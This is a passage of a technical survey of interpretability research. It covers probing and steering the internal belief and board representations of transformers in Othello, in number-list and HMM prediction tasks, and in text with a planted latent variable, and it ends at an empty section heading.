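The interventions show that the represented board affects the predicted moves, but the network may also compute those moves in other ways. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the full set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the represented board in these later positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses both the board and some shortcut.

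Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for rules in individual MLP neurons by fitting each neuron's activation with a decision tree that applies up to four tests to the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical neuron responds when a particular diagonal makes a particular square legal.

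To test such rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern. For squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8 per cent where a different pattern did. The rules clearly matter, but the move kept much of its probability in most positions, so the network must have other mechanisms.

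The rules take the contents of squares as their input, so they don't replace the board state. Singh and colleagues locate most of the rules in layers 5 and 6, after earlier layers have computed the board state. Some of that earlier computation is also local. For example, they cite a neuron in layer 1 that follows roughly this rule: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

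Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, make a stronger case for a unified board. An ordinary probe has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and label. Their probe instead learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each label, and gives the combination a score of

$$r_s^\top B f_c,$$

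where $B$ is a matrix computed linearly from the activation. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and its square vectors formed a curved sheet laid out like the board.

Any linear probe can make much of that saving. Only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters, are enough. The shared structure accounts only for the remaining saving of about 14 per cent. Edits with the new probe brought the errors close to zero, but so did edits with ordinary linear probes. Lee and colleagues also tuned the strength of each edit on the test position itself.

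Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labels, and conclude that the models learn the board's layout.

An accurate board probe doesn't guarantee that a network treats identical boards the same way. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a study by Vafa and colleagues of networks trained on championship games. A network would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small share of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. That network may have represented the board poorly, since there were far fewer championship games to train on. Even nonlinear probes misread at least 9 per cent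 of the squares in the network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games.

The network trained on random games does better. Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game but reaches only about 7 per cent by move 58. Linear probes could also tell legal moves from illegal ones, though nobody has yet tested whether the directions these probes found affect the network's choices. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the whole board. The boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

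This evidence suggests that the network trained on random games has an internal representation of the board, which it uses, and that it builds and reads this representation with many local rules. The representation's accuracy varies with the information required for each prediction, so a probe may find some squares of the hidden state and miss others.

### A network built by hand

A linear probe may still fail after relabelling, because the theory of prediction does not require beliefs to be linear in any convenient form. For example, Shai and colleagues report that a transformer Rick Goldstein built by hand at a June 2024 hackathon predicts RRXOR perfectly without a linear belief geometry.

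A network could number the 36 beliefs and store only the number, along a single direction. An MLP with enough units could then convert each number into the right next-token distribution. A linear probe would fail even though the activations identify every belief, because the beliefs vary in four dimensions and the probe's predictions from a single number would all lie on a straight line. This example is not necessarily Goldstein's design.

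Shai and colleagues treat linearity as an empirical finding about networks trained by gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues suggest that training might favour linear forms because a matrix multiplication lets each neuron pick out its own combination of linear features. A single network built by hand shows that a nonlinear solution exists, but not how often training would find one.

### Curved representations in Llama

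In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a curved representation. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long, comma-separated lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token distribution can be compared directly with the true one. After about 100 numbers, the two distributions were close.

They then recorded the activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. In one set of lists, the mean ranged from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100. In another, the mean stayed at 500 and the standard deviation ranged from 20 to 200. In the principal components, the activations from each set lie along a smooth curve, and together the means and standard deviations form a curved surface. Results were similar for other Llama models and for models from the OLMo and LFM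 families.

A single linear probe can't follow a curve all the way round, but a family of them can. Consider a circle, where the point at angle $\theta$ is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. No linear map returns $\theta$ for every point. But for any angle $\phi$, the linear probe with weights $(\cos\phi, \sin\phi)$ returns

$$\cos\theta\cos\phi + \sin\theta\sin\phi = \cos(\theta - \phi),$$

which is largest when $\phi = \theta$. An experimenter can run a probe for every angle and choose the one with the highest score. Sarfati and colleagues use the name "linear field probe" for such a family.

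They fitted one probe vector for each of nine means, spaced 50 apart. On held-out data, the probes identified the correct mean 87 per cent of the time at layer 0 and 99 per cent at layer 15, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Vectors for neighbouring means were similar, and the vector for 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400 without training on that mean. There would be no reason to expect probes for unrelated classes, such as cats and horses, to vary smoothly like this.

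The accuracies are less impressive than they look. The average of 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100 has a standard error of 10, so averaging the list would identify the right mean about 99 per cent of the time, and attention in the first layer can compute something close to an average. The high accuracies show that the activations contain the mean, but the shape of the representation is more interesting.

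Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe to separate lists with means of 300 and 350, then applied it to other pairs of neighbouring means. Its accuracy fell as the pairs got further from the original pair. This would happen if the model represented the means along a curve, because the direction from one mean to the next would keep turning. Where the curve has turned by 60 degrees, only half of the gap between two neighbours lies along the original direction, and at 90 degrees none of it does.

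Anyone repeating this test should refit the threshold for each pair. A probe with a fixed boundary at 325 would put 350 and 400 on the same side, even if all the means lay on a straight line.

A linear probe can succeed even when the activations lie on a curve. On the helix $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$, the third coordinate is $t$, so a linear probe for $t$ would have an R² of 1. Sarfati and colleagues make the same point with a helicoid, a surface shaped like a spiral ramp.

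### Why straight-line steering changes the spread

The curve matters more for interventions than for decoding. To move the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, the usual method adds half the difference between two average activations:

$$x' = x + 0.5\,(\bar{x}_{700} - \bar{x}_{300}).$$

Sarfati and colleagues found that when this kind of steering brought the mean of the output to 500, it also made the output much wider. The activations that produce a standard deviation of 100 lie on a curve, and the straight path leaves that curve for activations that produce a larger standard deviation. When they instead moved the activations along a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

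Steering along the difference between two probe vectors had the same fault as the straight path. Following the whole family of probes kept the spread roughly constant, but only for means between 300 and 500.

The choice of coordinates matters here too. An equal mixture of the normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224, so the halfway point between their probabilities is far too wide. Halfway between their log-probabilities, the result is different. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-probability of the number $n$ is

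$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,n - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,n^2 + \text{constant}.$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, this is a straight line in $\mu$, so the halfway point is exactly the normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. If the last layer held exact normal log-probabilities, straight-line steering would have kept the spread, leaving aside the final normalisation.

The extra width must therefore come from a departure from that ideal, probably in the tails. In a true normal distribution with a mean of 300, 700 is about 0.0003 times as likely as 300. Suppose the model's tails were heavier, so that 700 was about 0.007 times as likely, and the distribution centred on 700 had the same error in the other direction. Halfway between the two sets of log-probabilities, 300 would then be 61 per cent as likely as 500, instead of the correct 14 per cent.

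Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for any mean and spread by adding a shift for the mean to a separate shift for the spread, but the predictions didn't match the measured averages. The formula may explain this failure too. Near the output, we should expect a mismatch because the coefficient of $n$ is $\mu/\sigma^2$, which depends on both the mean and the spread. Raising the mean by 100 raises the coefficient by 0.01 when the standard deviation is 100, but only by 0.0025 when it is 200. A fairer test would look for a linear representation of $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$.

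The model also produces wide predictions without steering. When the mean of the incoming numbers switched from 300 to 700, its predictions moved quickly to the new mean but became much wider, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Straight-line steering may therefore push the activations towards a state that normally follows a sudden change in the data.

### Finding out why a linear probe failed

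An experimenter whose linear probe has failed can separate a missing variable, wrong coordinates and a curved representation with five checks:

1. Fit a small nonlinear probe to the trained network, to an untrained copy and to the raw tokens. If the trained network gives no advantage at any layer or in the joined layers, the variable is probably missing. A clear advantage, like the 1.7 per cent error against 25 per cent in Othello, suggests that it is present in another form.
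2. Split the data by anything that could change the meaning of the labels, such as odd and even positions or the last token. If linear probes succeed within each group but point in different directions, define the labels relative to that variable, as with "mine" and "yours".
3. Refit the linear probe to other versions of the target, such as log-odds. Convert the estimates back to probabilities before comparing errors, and choose the version on different sequences from those used for the final score. Log-odds are infinite when a belief is certain, as five of the RRXOR beliefs are, so these need a cap.
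4. Plot the average activation for each value of the variable, in order. If the points lie on a straight line but are unevenly spaced, a change of scale will fix the probe. If they lie on a bend, no change of scale will straighten it, because relabelling the points doesn't move them. In that case, fit a family of local probes and test it on values left out of the fit.
5. Steer the network using each candidate, and measure the quantities that should stay fixed as well as the one that should change. In Othello, edits with the nonlinear and linear probes worked about equally well, with 0.12 and 0.10 errors, so they couldn't settle which coordinates were better. In Llama, the mean reached its target on both the straight and the curved path, and only the spread showed that the straight path was wrong.

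## Pretrained language models reading sequences from a known source

A network trained on Mess3 already has the rules of Mess3 in its weights, so it uses the tokens only to work out the current state. A general language model was not trained on the source, so it has to infer both the rules and the current state from the tokens in its prompt. For a source with four hidden states and four possible tokens, the rules have 24 free parameters, 12 for transitions between states and 12 for emissions.

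The theory carries over with little change. An observer who doesn't know the rules can assign a probability to every HMM she considers possible, as she did with the two generators in the Mess3 mixture. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that in-context learning (picking up a pattern from the prompt with no change to the weights) works the same way, by narrowing down the possible sources. They show that any network that predicts varied data well must learn in context, but the result covers only patterns that belong to its training data. Long strings of HMM symbols look nothing like ordinary text, so the argument doesn't guarantee that a language model can follow them. Llama did manage a simpler case, the lists of normally distributed numbers, where it had to infer only a mean and a spread.

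### How close the predictions come

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested Qwen and Llama models on 234 HMM settings. With up to 2,048 tokens of context, the models often came close to the accuracy of a predictor that knew the true rules. That predictor followed only the most likely path of hidden states, so it was not quite an ideal observer. The models needed more tokens when the source was more random or its state changed slowly. On a record of mouse decisions, a model with more than 1,000 trials in its prompt predicted 86.2 per cent of choices, compared with 82.2 per cent for an HMM-based model built by neuroscientists.

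The same group used exact beliefs in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They tested 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 75 settings. Each setting has four hidden states, and the settings combine five levels of randomness in the moves between them, five in the emissions, and three alphabet sizes (two, four or eight tokens). For each setting, the researchers sampled 4,096 sequences and compared predictions at lengths doubling from 4 to 4,096 tokens. They used only the probabilities that a model assigned to the source's tokens, rescaled to add up to 1.

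Twenty-seven of these settings don't test belief tracking. In them, either the next state doesn't depend on the current one or the tokens reveal nothing about the state, so the ideal prediction never changes. The researchers dropped one setting in which the source repeats a single token forever, because most models failed to keep repeating it.

The models' predictions generally approached the ideal observer's as the context grew, most consistently for the Qwen models. The Llama and Gemma models' predictions stayed further from the ideal observer's on very random sources, and Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse at 4,096 tokens. The OLMo models did worst, and their predictions deteriorated from about 1,000 tokens on.

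The researchers also compared the models with four kinds of predictor that learn from the prompt alone:

| Predictor | What it learns from the prompt |
|---|---|
| Baum–Welch | the HMM's own probabilities, by repeated re-estimation |
| Linear n-gram | a weight for each token at each of the last $n$ positions |
| Non-linear n-gram | a separate prediction for each combination of the last $n$ tokens |
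| Spectral | update matrices for a belief, from the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples |

None of the four algorithms matched the models on every source at every length. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch because it predicts well after only a few tokens, while the models improve gradually. But they gave Baum–Welch the number of hidden states, so its early lead shows only that the models don't run that algorithm with that information. The models might still estimate an HMM in some slower way. The researchers also proved that a transformer could carry out any of the other three algorithms, so determining which one the models use depends on what their activations contain.

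### Principal components first, then ridge regression

For this they used Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. The probe works in two stages, separately for each layer:

1. Record activations for 80 per cent of the sequences, subtract their average $\bar{x}$, and find the top $k$ principal components, the columns of a matrix $U$.
2. Fit a ridge probe from the $k$ coordinates along those components to the belief of an ideal observer who knows the rules.

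For a new activation $x$, the estimate is

$$\hat{b} = M U^\top (x - \bar{x}) + c,$$

where $M$ and $c$ come from the ridge regression. The remaining 20 per cent of sequences provide the score.

The researchers restrict the probe to make it more likely to read features the model uses. Dropping low-variance directions before the fit guards against the failure of the least-squares probe on Mess3, though the model may still not use some high-variance directions.

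The restriction also reduces how well a probe can fit by chance. About 3,277 sequences are used for fitting. If each position has its own probe, a least-squares probe with all 2,048 inputs would score about 0.63 on shuffled beliefs in the fitting data, while one with nine inputs would score 0.003.

The same probe has to work for thousands of prompts, and the model infers the source's rules from scratch in each one. A good fit therefore means that the model uses roughly the same activation directions each time. The probe fit well for a source with three states and three tokens. At layer 20, after 2,048 tokens, its estimates formed a fractal-like pattern in the triangle of possible probabilities for the three states, similar to the pattern in networks trained on a single source. The pattern was still visibly blurred even where R² was high.

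With nine components, R² was high in layers 0 to 3 and 20 to 26 but lower in between. With 243, the probe recovered the beliefs almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. So the middle layers also contain the beliefs, but spread over many lower-variance directions. Noisier sources needed more components.

The score with 243 components is less impressive than the score with nine. A source with three possible tokens has 243 possible five-token endings. If the activations for each ending formed a tight cluster, a probe with 243 inputs could fit each ending separately, so a model that only kept the last five tokens might also score well.

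### Three patches

To find out whether the model uses the beliefs, the researchers took 1,024 pairs of sequences for which an ideal observer would disagree about the most likely state. They ran the model on one sequence and changed its activation at one layer and position, using the other sequence in one of three ways:

- A full patch replaces the whole activation.
- A subspace patch replaces only the coordinates along the top eight components.
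- A probe-inverse patch uses the probe to steer to the other sequence's belief, as Emneby and colleagues did on Mess3.

They then checked how often the model's top token matched the one an ideal observer would predict from the other belief. Two of the sources, both with four states and four tokens, are useful to compare. The memory factor in the table is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. It gives the share of any knowledge about the state that remains after each move when no new evidence arrives.

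| | Slow, noisy source | Fast, clear source |
|---|---|---|
| Memory factor | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Randomness of moves (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Randomness of emissions (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A good prediction needs | many past tokens | little more than the last token |

All three patches steered the output on both sources. On the slow source, however, all three failed in layers 0 to 2, even the full patch, although the probe already fitted well there.

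The researchers conclude that later computation bypasses the information in those layers. The architecture suggests this happens because a patch at one position leaves earlier positions unchanged, so later layers can still read the original tokens there. On the slow source, the prediction depends heavily on those earlier tokens, so they outweigh the patch. On the fast source, it depends almost entirely on the last token, whose activation the patch replaces.

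Further patches support this reading. Replacing only the position before the current one changed little. On noisy sources, replacing the previous four to six positions was often enough to transfer the other prediction, mainly in later layers.

Successful patches in the late layers don't show whether the model stores a belief or a next-token prediction. No attention follows the last layer, so a full patch there must reproduce the model's own prediction for the other sequence. The subspace patch is more informative, because it shows that eight directions out of 2,048 are enough. But with four tokens and four states, the next-token distribution will usually determine the belief, as in Mess3, so those directions could encode either. The two-token settings would be a better test, since a prediction there is one number while a belief varies in three dimensions.

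The probe and patching results differed most for OLMo-2-1B. A probe recovered the ideal beliefs with a high R², but every kind of patch failed, including the full one. If a full patch at the last layer doesn't produce the ideal prediction, the model would not have made that prediction on the unpatched sequence either. The failure therefore reflects OLMo's poor predictions as much as its internal workings. OLMo is still a clear case of a model whose output doesn't reflect the beliefs contained in its activations.

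### A grid that copying can draw

A dispute about another task shows how a geometric structure can appear in context as a by-product. Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks on a 4 × 4 grid of unrelated words, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. After about 1,000 words, the model gave roughly 90 per cent of its probability to valid next words, and its average activations for each word formed the grid when projected onto their principal components. They inferred that the model reorganises its representations and then uses them to predict the next word.

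*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts 2026) gives a simpler explanation. An induction circuit predicts that if B followed A earlier, B is likely to follow A again. It needs previous-token heads, which are attention heads that copy information from the previous token, and lookup heads, which find what followed the current token earlier. Switching off the 32 strongest lookup heads cut accuracy from 0.90 to about 0.40 but left the grid intact. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to about 0.30 and destroyed the grid. Switching off random heads made little difference.

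Previous-token heads mix each word's vector with a neighbour's, which moves neighbours' vectors closer together. Arditi started from 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and the grid appeared after this single step.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) replied by testing prompts that mix walks on a grid and a ring. Both shapes appeared in the activations at once, in separate subspaces, which they say is hard to explain by copying alone. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved predictions about 45 per cent of the way towards the grid, while adding random or shuffled directions had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the whole graph in parallel.

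One part of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. Late patches from a grid prompt raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never followed the current word in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have occurred many times in the grid prompt, so the patches may only have carried over what the copying heads had found there. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) is closer to Arditi's view. It found that open models struggled to use new meanings defined in the prompt even when their activations encoded them.

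### A short window instead of a belief

Copying pairs can't explain the HMM results, at least on the slow source. On that source, a probe recovered the predictions of a bigram model, which uses only the last token, well, but patching toward those predictions had almost no effect. Patching toward the predictions of a linear n-gram model with a four-token window worked on both sources, and worked better than patching toward the spectral predictor's. On the slow source, the language model's own predictions matched the linear n-gram's after 64 tokens, but still differed from the bigram and spectral predictors' at 4,096.

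The researchers conclude that the models learn something like a predictor with a short window rather than optimal step-by-step inference, even where a longer memory would lower the loss.

The patching evidence for this is indirect. A patch counts as a success if the output agrees with the chosen predictor's output, so a predictor whose outputs resemble the model's has an advantage, whatever the model computes internally. The spectral predictor was the only alternative compared here that updates a belief token by token, and the version in the detailed patching results replaces a matrix inverse with a transpose, which makes it more stable but biased. Its poor results are stronger evidence against that estimator than against belief tracking, especially since patches aimed at the ideal observer's belief worked on both sources.

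The length of the prompt may also favour a linear window. Four tokens can form 65,536 eight-token strings, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens can't contain enough examples to learn a separate prediction for each. A linear n-gram with the same window has only 128 weights. The group found that probes could also recover such weights from the activations, but they report this as squared error. The weights learned from different prompts of one source should be fairly similar, so guessing their average might also give a low squared error.

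The clearest evidence for a window comes from a small transformer the group trained on a single HMM with three states and three tokens. It had one layer, one attention head and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and its attention fell almost entirely on a few recent tokens. The group fitted a probe to predict the last eight tokens from the activations after the attention layer, then combined it with the best linear map from those eight tokens to the next one. The combined map was almost identical to the one the network had learned. The match improved as they lengthened the window and levelled off at about six tokens.

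A closer comparison showed that, after attention, the activations encoded the tokens as a sum of separate contributions. The final predictions, however, agreed almost perfectly with a full table of token combinations, so the MLP must supply the interactions between tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues found the same two steps for Mess3 and described them as a constrained form of belief updating.

The small network also has little alternative to using a window, because its single attention layer reads only token embeddings, so no position can use a belief computed at an earlier one. Qwen has 28 layers and no such limit, so the small network is poor evidence about it. The window also grew unexpectedly wider when the state changed more randomly. The paper attributes this to slower mixing, but by its own definition such sources mix faster.

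Larger networks trained on HMMs can come much closer to exact inference. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters matched the uncertainty of the exact step-by-step observer to within 0.000075 bits on sequences of up to 20 tokens, the length it was trained on. At 30 tokens the error was 0.0125 bits, about 170 times larger but still small. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (2024) found that a fixed number of layers was enough for randomly chosen HMMs, while more structured ones needed a number of layers that grew roughly with the logarithm of the sequence length.

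### How much a window misses

The two accounts conflict only if tokens outside the window still matter. Suppose an observer of a two-state source gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, and the next eight tokens carry no information about the state. If the memory factor is 0.5, only $0.5^8$, or about 0.004, of the probability's original distance from 0.5 remains, so it falls to 0.502. If the factor is 0.9, then $0.9^8$, or about 0.43, of that distance remains, and the probability is still 0.67. A predictor that uses only those eight tokens would give 0.5 in both cases, which is nearly correct for the first source but off by about 0.17 for the second.

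Informative tokens make the older ones matter less. Let $\lambda$ be the memory factor, and let each of the two states emit its own token with probability $r$. An update on token $x$ multiplies a small difference between two beliefs by $\lambda r(1-r)/\Pr(x)^2$. In the long run, the typical factor per token is therefore at most

$$4\lambda r(1-r).$$

| Memory factor | Chance that a state emits its own token | Typical share left after eight tokens |
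|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (no information) | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 (no information) | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | at most 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | at most 0.012 |

A window fails badly only when the state is persistent and the tokens are very noisy. Even the slow source in the patching experiments may not be noisy enough. If its four states were symmetric, its emission randomness of 0.75 would mean each state emits its own token about 65 per cent of the time and each of the other three about 12 per cent. A window of moderate length would then give nearly the same beliefs as the whole history.

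This kind of forgetting is general. *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* (2017) gives a three-state example in which the last 40 or so updates almost entirely determine the belief, whatever its starting point. For Mess3, the weights that Piotrowski and colleagues derived from belief updating are multiplied by $1-3x$ for each token of distance, which is exactly the source's memory factor. A belief-based account therefore also predicts that attention fades with distance, so finding this pattern doesn't favour the window account.

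Good average predictions can't decide the matter either. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove that for any HMM with $n$ states, the best predictor with a window of $\ell$ tokens has an average excess loss of at most

$$\frac{\log n}{\ell},$$

however slowly the source forgets. Whenever older tokens would have improved a prediction, the next token reveals some of what they contained, and the whole past holds at most $\log n$ of information about the future. For four states, 140 tokens bring the loss within 0.01 nats of the ideal.

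The Even process, one of the examples that Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues use, shows that a small increase in average loss can hide a much larger error in some contexts. The process has two hidden states and always emits an even number of 1s between two 0s. Suppose it emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability whenever both are allowed. After eight 1s in a row, a predictor with an eight-token window can't tell whether the run's length so far is even or odd, so it gives a 0 a probability of one third. An observer who remembers where the last 0 was knows that the probability is either one half or zero. Such windows occur only one time in sixteen, so the error raises the average loss by about 0.011 nats per token.

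The patching experiments could make the same distinction with different pairs. The researchers required the two beliefs in a pair to disagree, but let the recent tokens differ too, so a model that used only recent tokens could have produced the same results. Two prompts from the Even process can end in the same eight 1s, while the full run of 1s has an even length in one and an odd length in the other. A model with an eight-token window would have to make the same prediction for both.

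## Natural text with a planted or an unknown hidden variable

To compute an exact belief, an experimenter needs the rules of the source, and nobody can write those down for ordinary text. Its hidden states might include the topic, the writer's mood or the person that "she" refers to, but there is no agreed list of them and no known transition probabilities between them. Researchers therefore can't train a probe to predict an ideal observer's beliefs. Instead, they have either added a hidden variable with known rules to otherwise ordinary text, or searched a language model's activations for simplexes and then worked out what the corners represent.

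### Steering a variable into the text

In Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea's *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, a teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, writes the training data. At every token, Jerpelea adds one of eight fixed vectors to the teacher's residual stream in layers 12 to 23, which makes some words slightly more likely. Each vector is the direction of a feature the teacher already represents. The eight features are unrelated, and their directions are almost at right angles to each other.

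A Markov chain with eight states arranged in a ring determines which vector is active. At each token, the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.95 and moves to each of the two neighbouring states with probability 0.025, so a state lasts about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea draws the whole path before the teacher generates any text, so the text cannot influence it. The corpus has 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. It reads roughly like web text, with some odd phrases, such as a game that "will keep a relaxing feeling with a definite imperative aim". A student transformer with 110 million parameters then learns from this text alone, starting from random weights.

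*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) gave some reason to expect that such steering would leave a trace. Students fine-tuned on innocuous-looking data from a steered teacher picked up both the teacher's bias and the steering vector itself, in the same layers where the teacher had received it.

The ideal observer of Jerpelea's corpus knows the chain and has a copy of the teacher. To update on a token, she runs the teacher on the text so far with each of the eight vectors in turn and notes how probable each run makes that token. Her new belief is

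$$b_t(j) \propto \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}\, \Pr\nolimits_j(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $T$ is the ring's transition matrix and $\Pr_j$ is the teacher's probability with vector $j$ active. This is the usual update, except that the token-labelled matrices change with the text.

This works only because Jerpelea recomputes the transformer's stored results for earlier positions, without steering, before every token. The next token therefore depends only on the visible text and the current state. A transformer normally keeps these results so that later positions can attend to them. If they were computed under steering, they would contain traces of earlier steering vectors, and the next token would depend on the whole path of hidden states. After 100 tokens, the ring allows more than $10^{48}$ paths.

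### How much of the belief the student has

Jerpelea fitted a ridge probe on 4,000 documents that the student had not seen and tested it on 1,000 more. The probe had an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. Its most probable state was the true one 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for guessing.

An R² of 0.49 is not comparable to the scores above 0.99 for Mess3, because the observer has the teacher's exact probabilities, while the student has to estimate their effects from text. Even the best possible student would fall short of 1 by an unknown amount. Each token also provides only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence. At 0.1 nats per token, 20 tokens change the odds between the true state and a rival by a factor of only about seven.

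Two control students help explain the score. The first, trained on unsteered text, had a low R² but still identified the state more often than chance, because the eight features also occur in normal writing. The second was trained on text steered with the same eight vectors, but at each switch the variable jumped to any of the seven other states with equal probability. On the ring documents, this student had an R² of 0.41 and identified the true state about 52 per cent of the time.

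A network can therefore get most of the score without using the ring, by recognising from the recent words which vector is active. The remaining 0.08 might come from knowing the chain, and a calculation suggests why that would help. If the tokens stopped carrying evidence, knowledge of roughly which side of the ring the variable is on would shrink by a factor of $0.95 + 0.05\cos 45^\circ$, or about 0.985, per token, so 74 per cent of it would remain after 20 tokens. If the variable could jump to any state, the factor would be 0.943 and only 31 per cent would remain.

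To check this, Jerpelea scored the probes only on the part of each document before the first switch. The two students were indistinguishable there, as expected if the ring student's advantage comes from knowing where the variable can go next. The gap of 0.08 may be an underestimate of that advantage, because moving a belief one step along the chain is a linear operation, and a probe fitted on ring documents can perform part of it for a student that never learned the ring.

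### A ring made by averaging

The belief geometry doesn't determine the positions of the activations that would represent certainty about each of the eight states. Interpretability researchers often call the arrangement of these points concept geometry. The points could be evenly spaced, or they could form a ring with neighbours close together. A linear probe can score equally well in both cases, because it can map almost any arrangement of eight points onto a regular simplex.

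Jerpelea first averaged the student's activations over all tokens in each state. In layers 9 to 11, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order when plotted on their first two principal components. Jerpelea then showed that this ring could be an artifact of the averaging. Just after a switch from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still carry traces of state 2. The previous state is always a neighbour, so these traces would pull each state's average towards those of its neighbours.

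A little mixing between neighbouring states is enough to produce a false ring. Suppose the eight states have perpendicular vectors of length 1, so every pair is 1.41 apart, and a fifth of each state's average comes from its two neighbours. Neighbouring averages are then 1.00 apart and all other pairs at least 1.14. The first two principal components of the averages show a perfect ring in the right order, although the original vectors have no such arrangement. Arditi produced a false grid from random vectors in the same way.

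The corrected test uses only tokens from before the first switch, so that no earlier state can leak in. The ring disappeared from the first two principal components. Jerpelea then looked for it directly, by fitting two directions $u$ and $v$ such that the average for state $i$, measured from the centre of all eight, is close to

$$u\cos(2\pi i/8) + v\sin(2\pi i/8).$$

At layer 11, this pattern explained 38 per cent of the variance between the averages. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, the true order fitted best. For both control students, the true order ranked somewhere in the middle.

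The first-place rank is unlikely to be luck. Even if layer 11 was the best of twelve layers, the chance of a first place would be at most about 0.5 per cent. The effect is modest, however, because such a fit explains two sevenths (29 per cent) of the variance on average over all 2,520 orders, whatever the eight points are.

It is less clear whether the ring reflects how the student represents the states themselves or only its beliefs about which state is current. Even before the first switch, an ideal observer has to allow for the chance that one has happened. If she is certain of state 3 and then reads ten uninformative tokens, she gives it a probability of 0.64, its two neighbours 0.16 each, and the states two steps away 0.02 each. Activations that encode this belief will, on average, lie closer to those for states 2 and 4 than to those for more distant states, even if the network gives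 all eight states evenly spaced directions. If the source could jump to any state, the other seven would get 0.056 each and no ring would form, which fits the control student's result. The corrected test therefore rules out traces of past states as the cause of the ring, but not the student's uncertainty about the current state. To test whether the states themselves form a ring, an experimenter could reverse the regression, predicting activations from beliefs, and check whether the vectors fitted for the eight states form one.

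Word statistics could also explain the ring. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives circular arrangements, such as those of the months, from how often pairs of words occur near each other. In Jerpelea's corpus, words favoured by state 3 occur near words favoured by states 2 and 4, so this account predicts a ring. Jerpelea did not intervene on the ring and calls the evidence for it correlational.

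### Doubt between two days of the week

Pretrained models also arrange the seven days of the week in a ring. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a point between Monday and Tuesday represents doubt between the two. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to the direction of one day or the other. With an even split, they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than with full commitment to one day.

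The activations were near Monday or Wednesday. If the encoding of beliefs were linear, a belief split evenly between the two days would lie halfway along the straight line between them. On a regular seven-sided ring, that point is 62 per cent of the way from the centre to Tuesday.

This is evidence against a belief simplex in the plane of the ring, but not against one elsewhere. Beliefs about seven days vary in six dimensions, and the plane has only two. The prompts also describe a timetable that includes both days, which is not quite the same as uncertainty about a single hidden day.

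The positions between days on the ring may not mean anything. Gupta and colleagues collected web excerpts that end in the name of a day and removed from the activations the shift that the preceding words caused equally for all seven days. The activations then fell into seven clusters, with few points between them. Steering around the ring at layer 2 changed the output in steps, with most of the change between the days, while steering at layer 28, close to the output, changed it smoothly. A smooth curve is easy to draw through seven points, so the curve alone is not evidence that the model uses the positions between them.

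### Searching without a target

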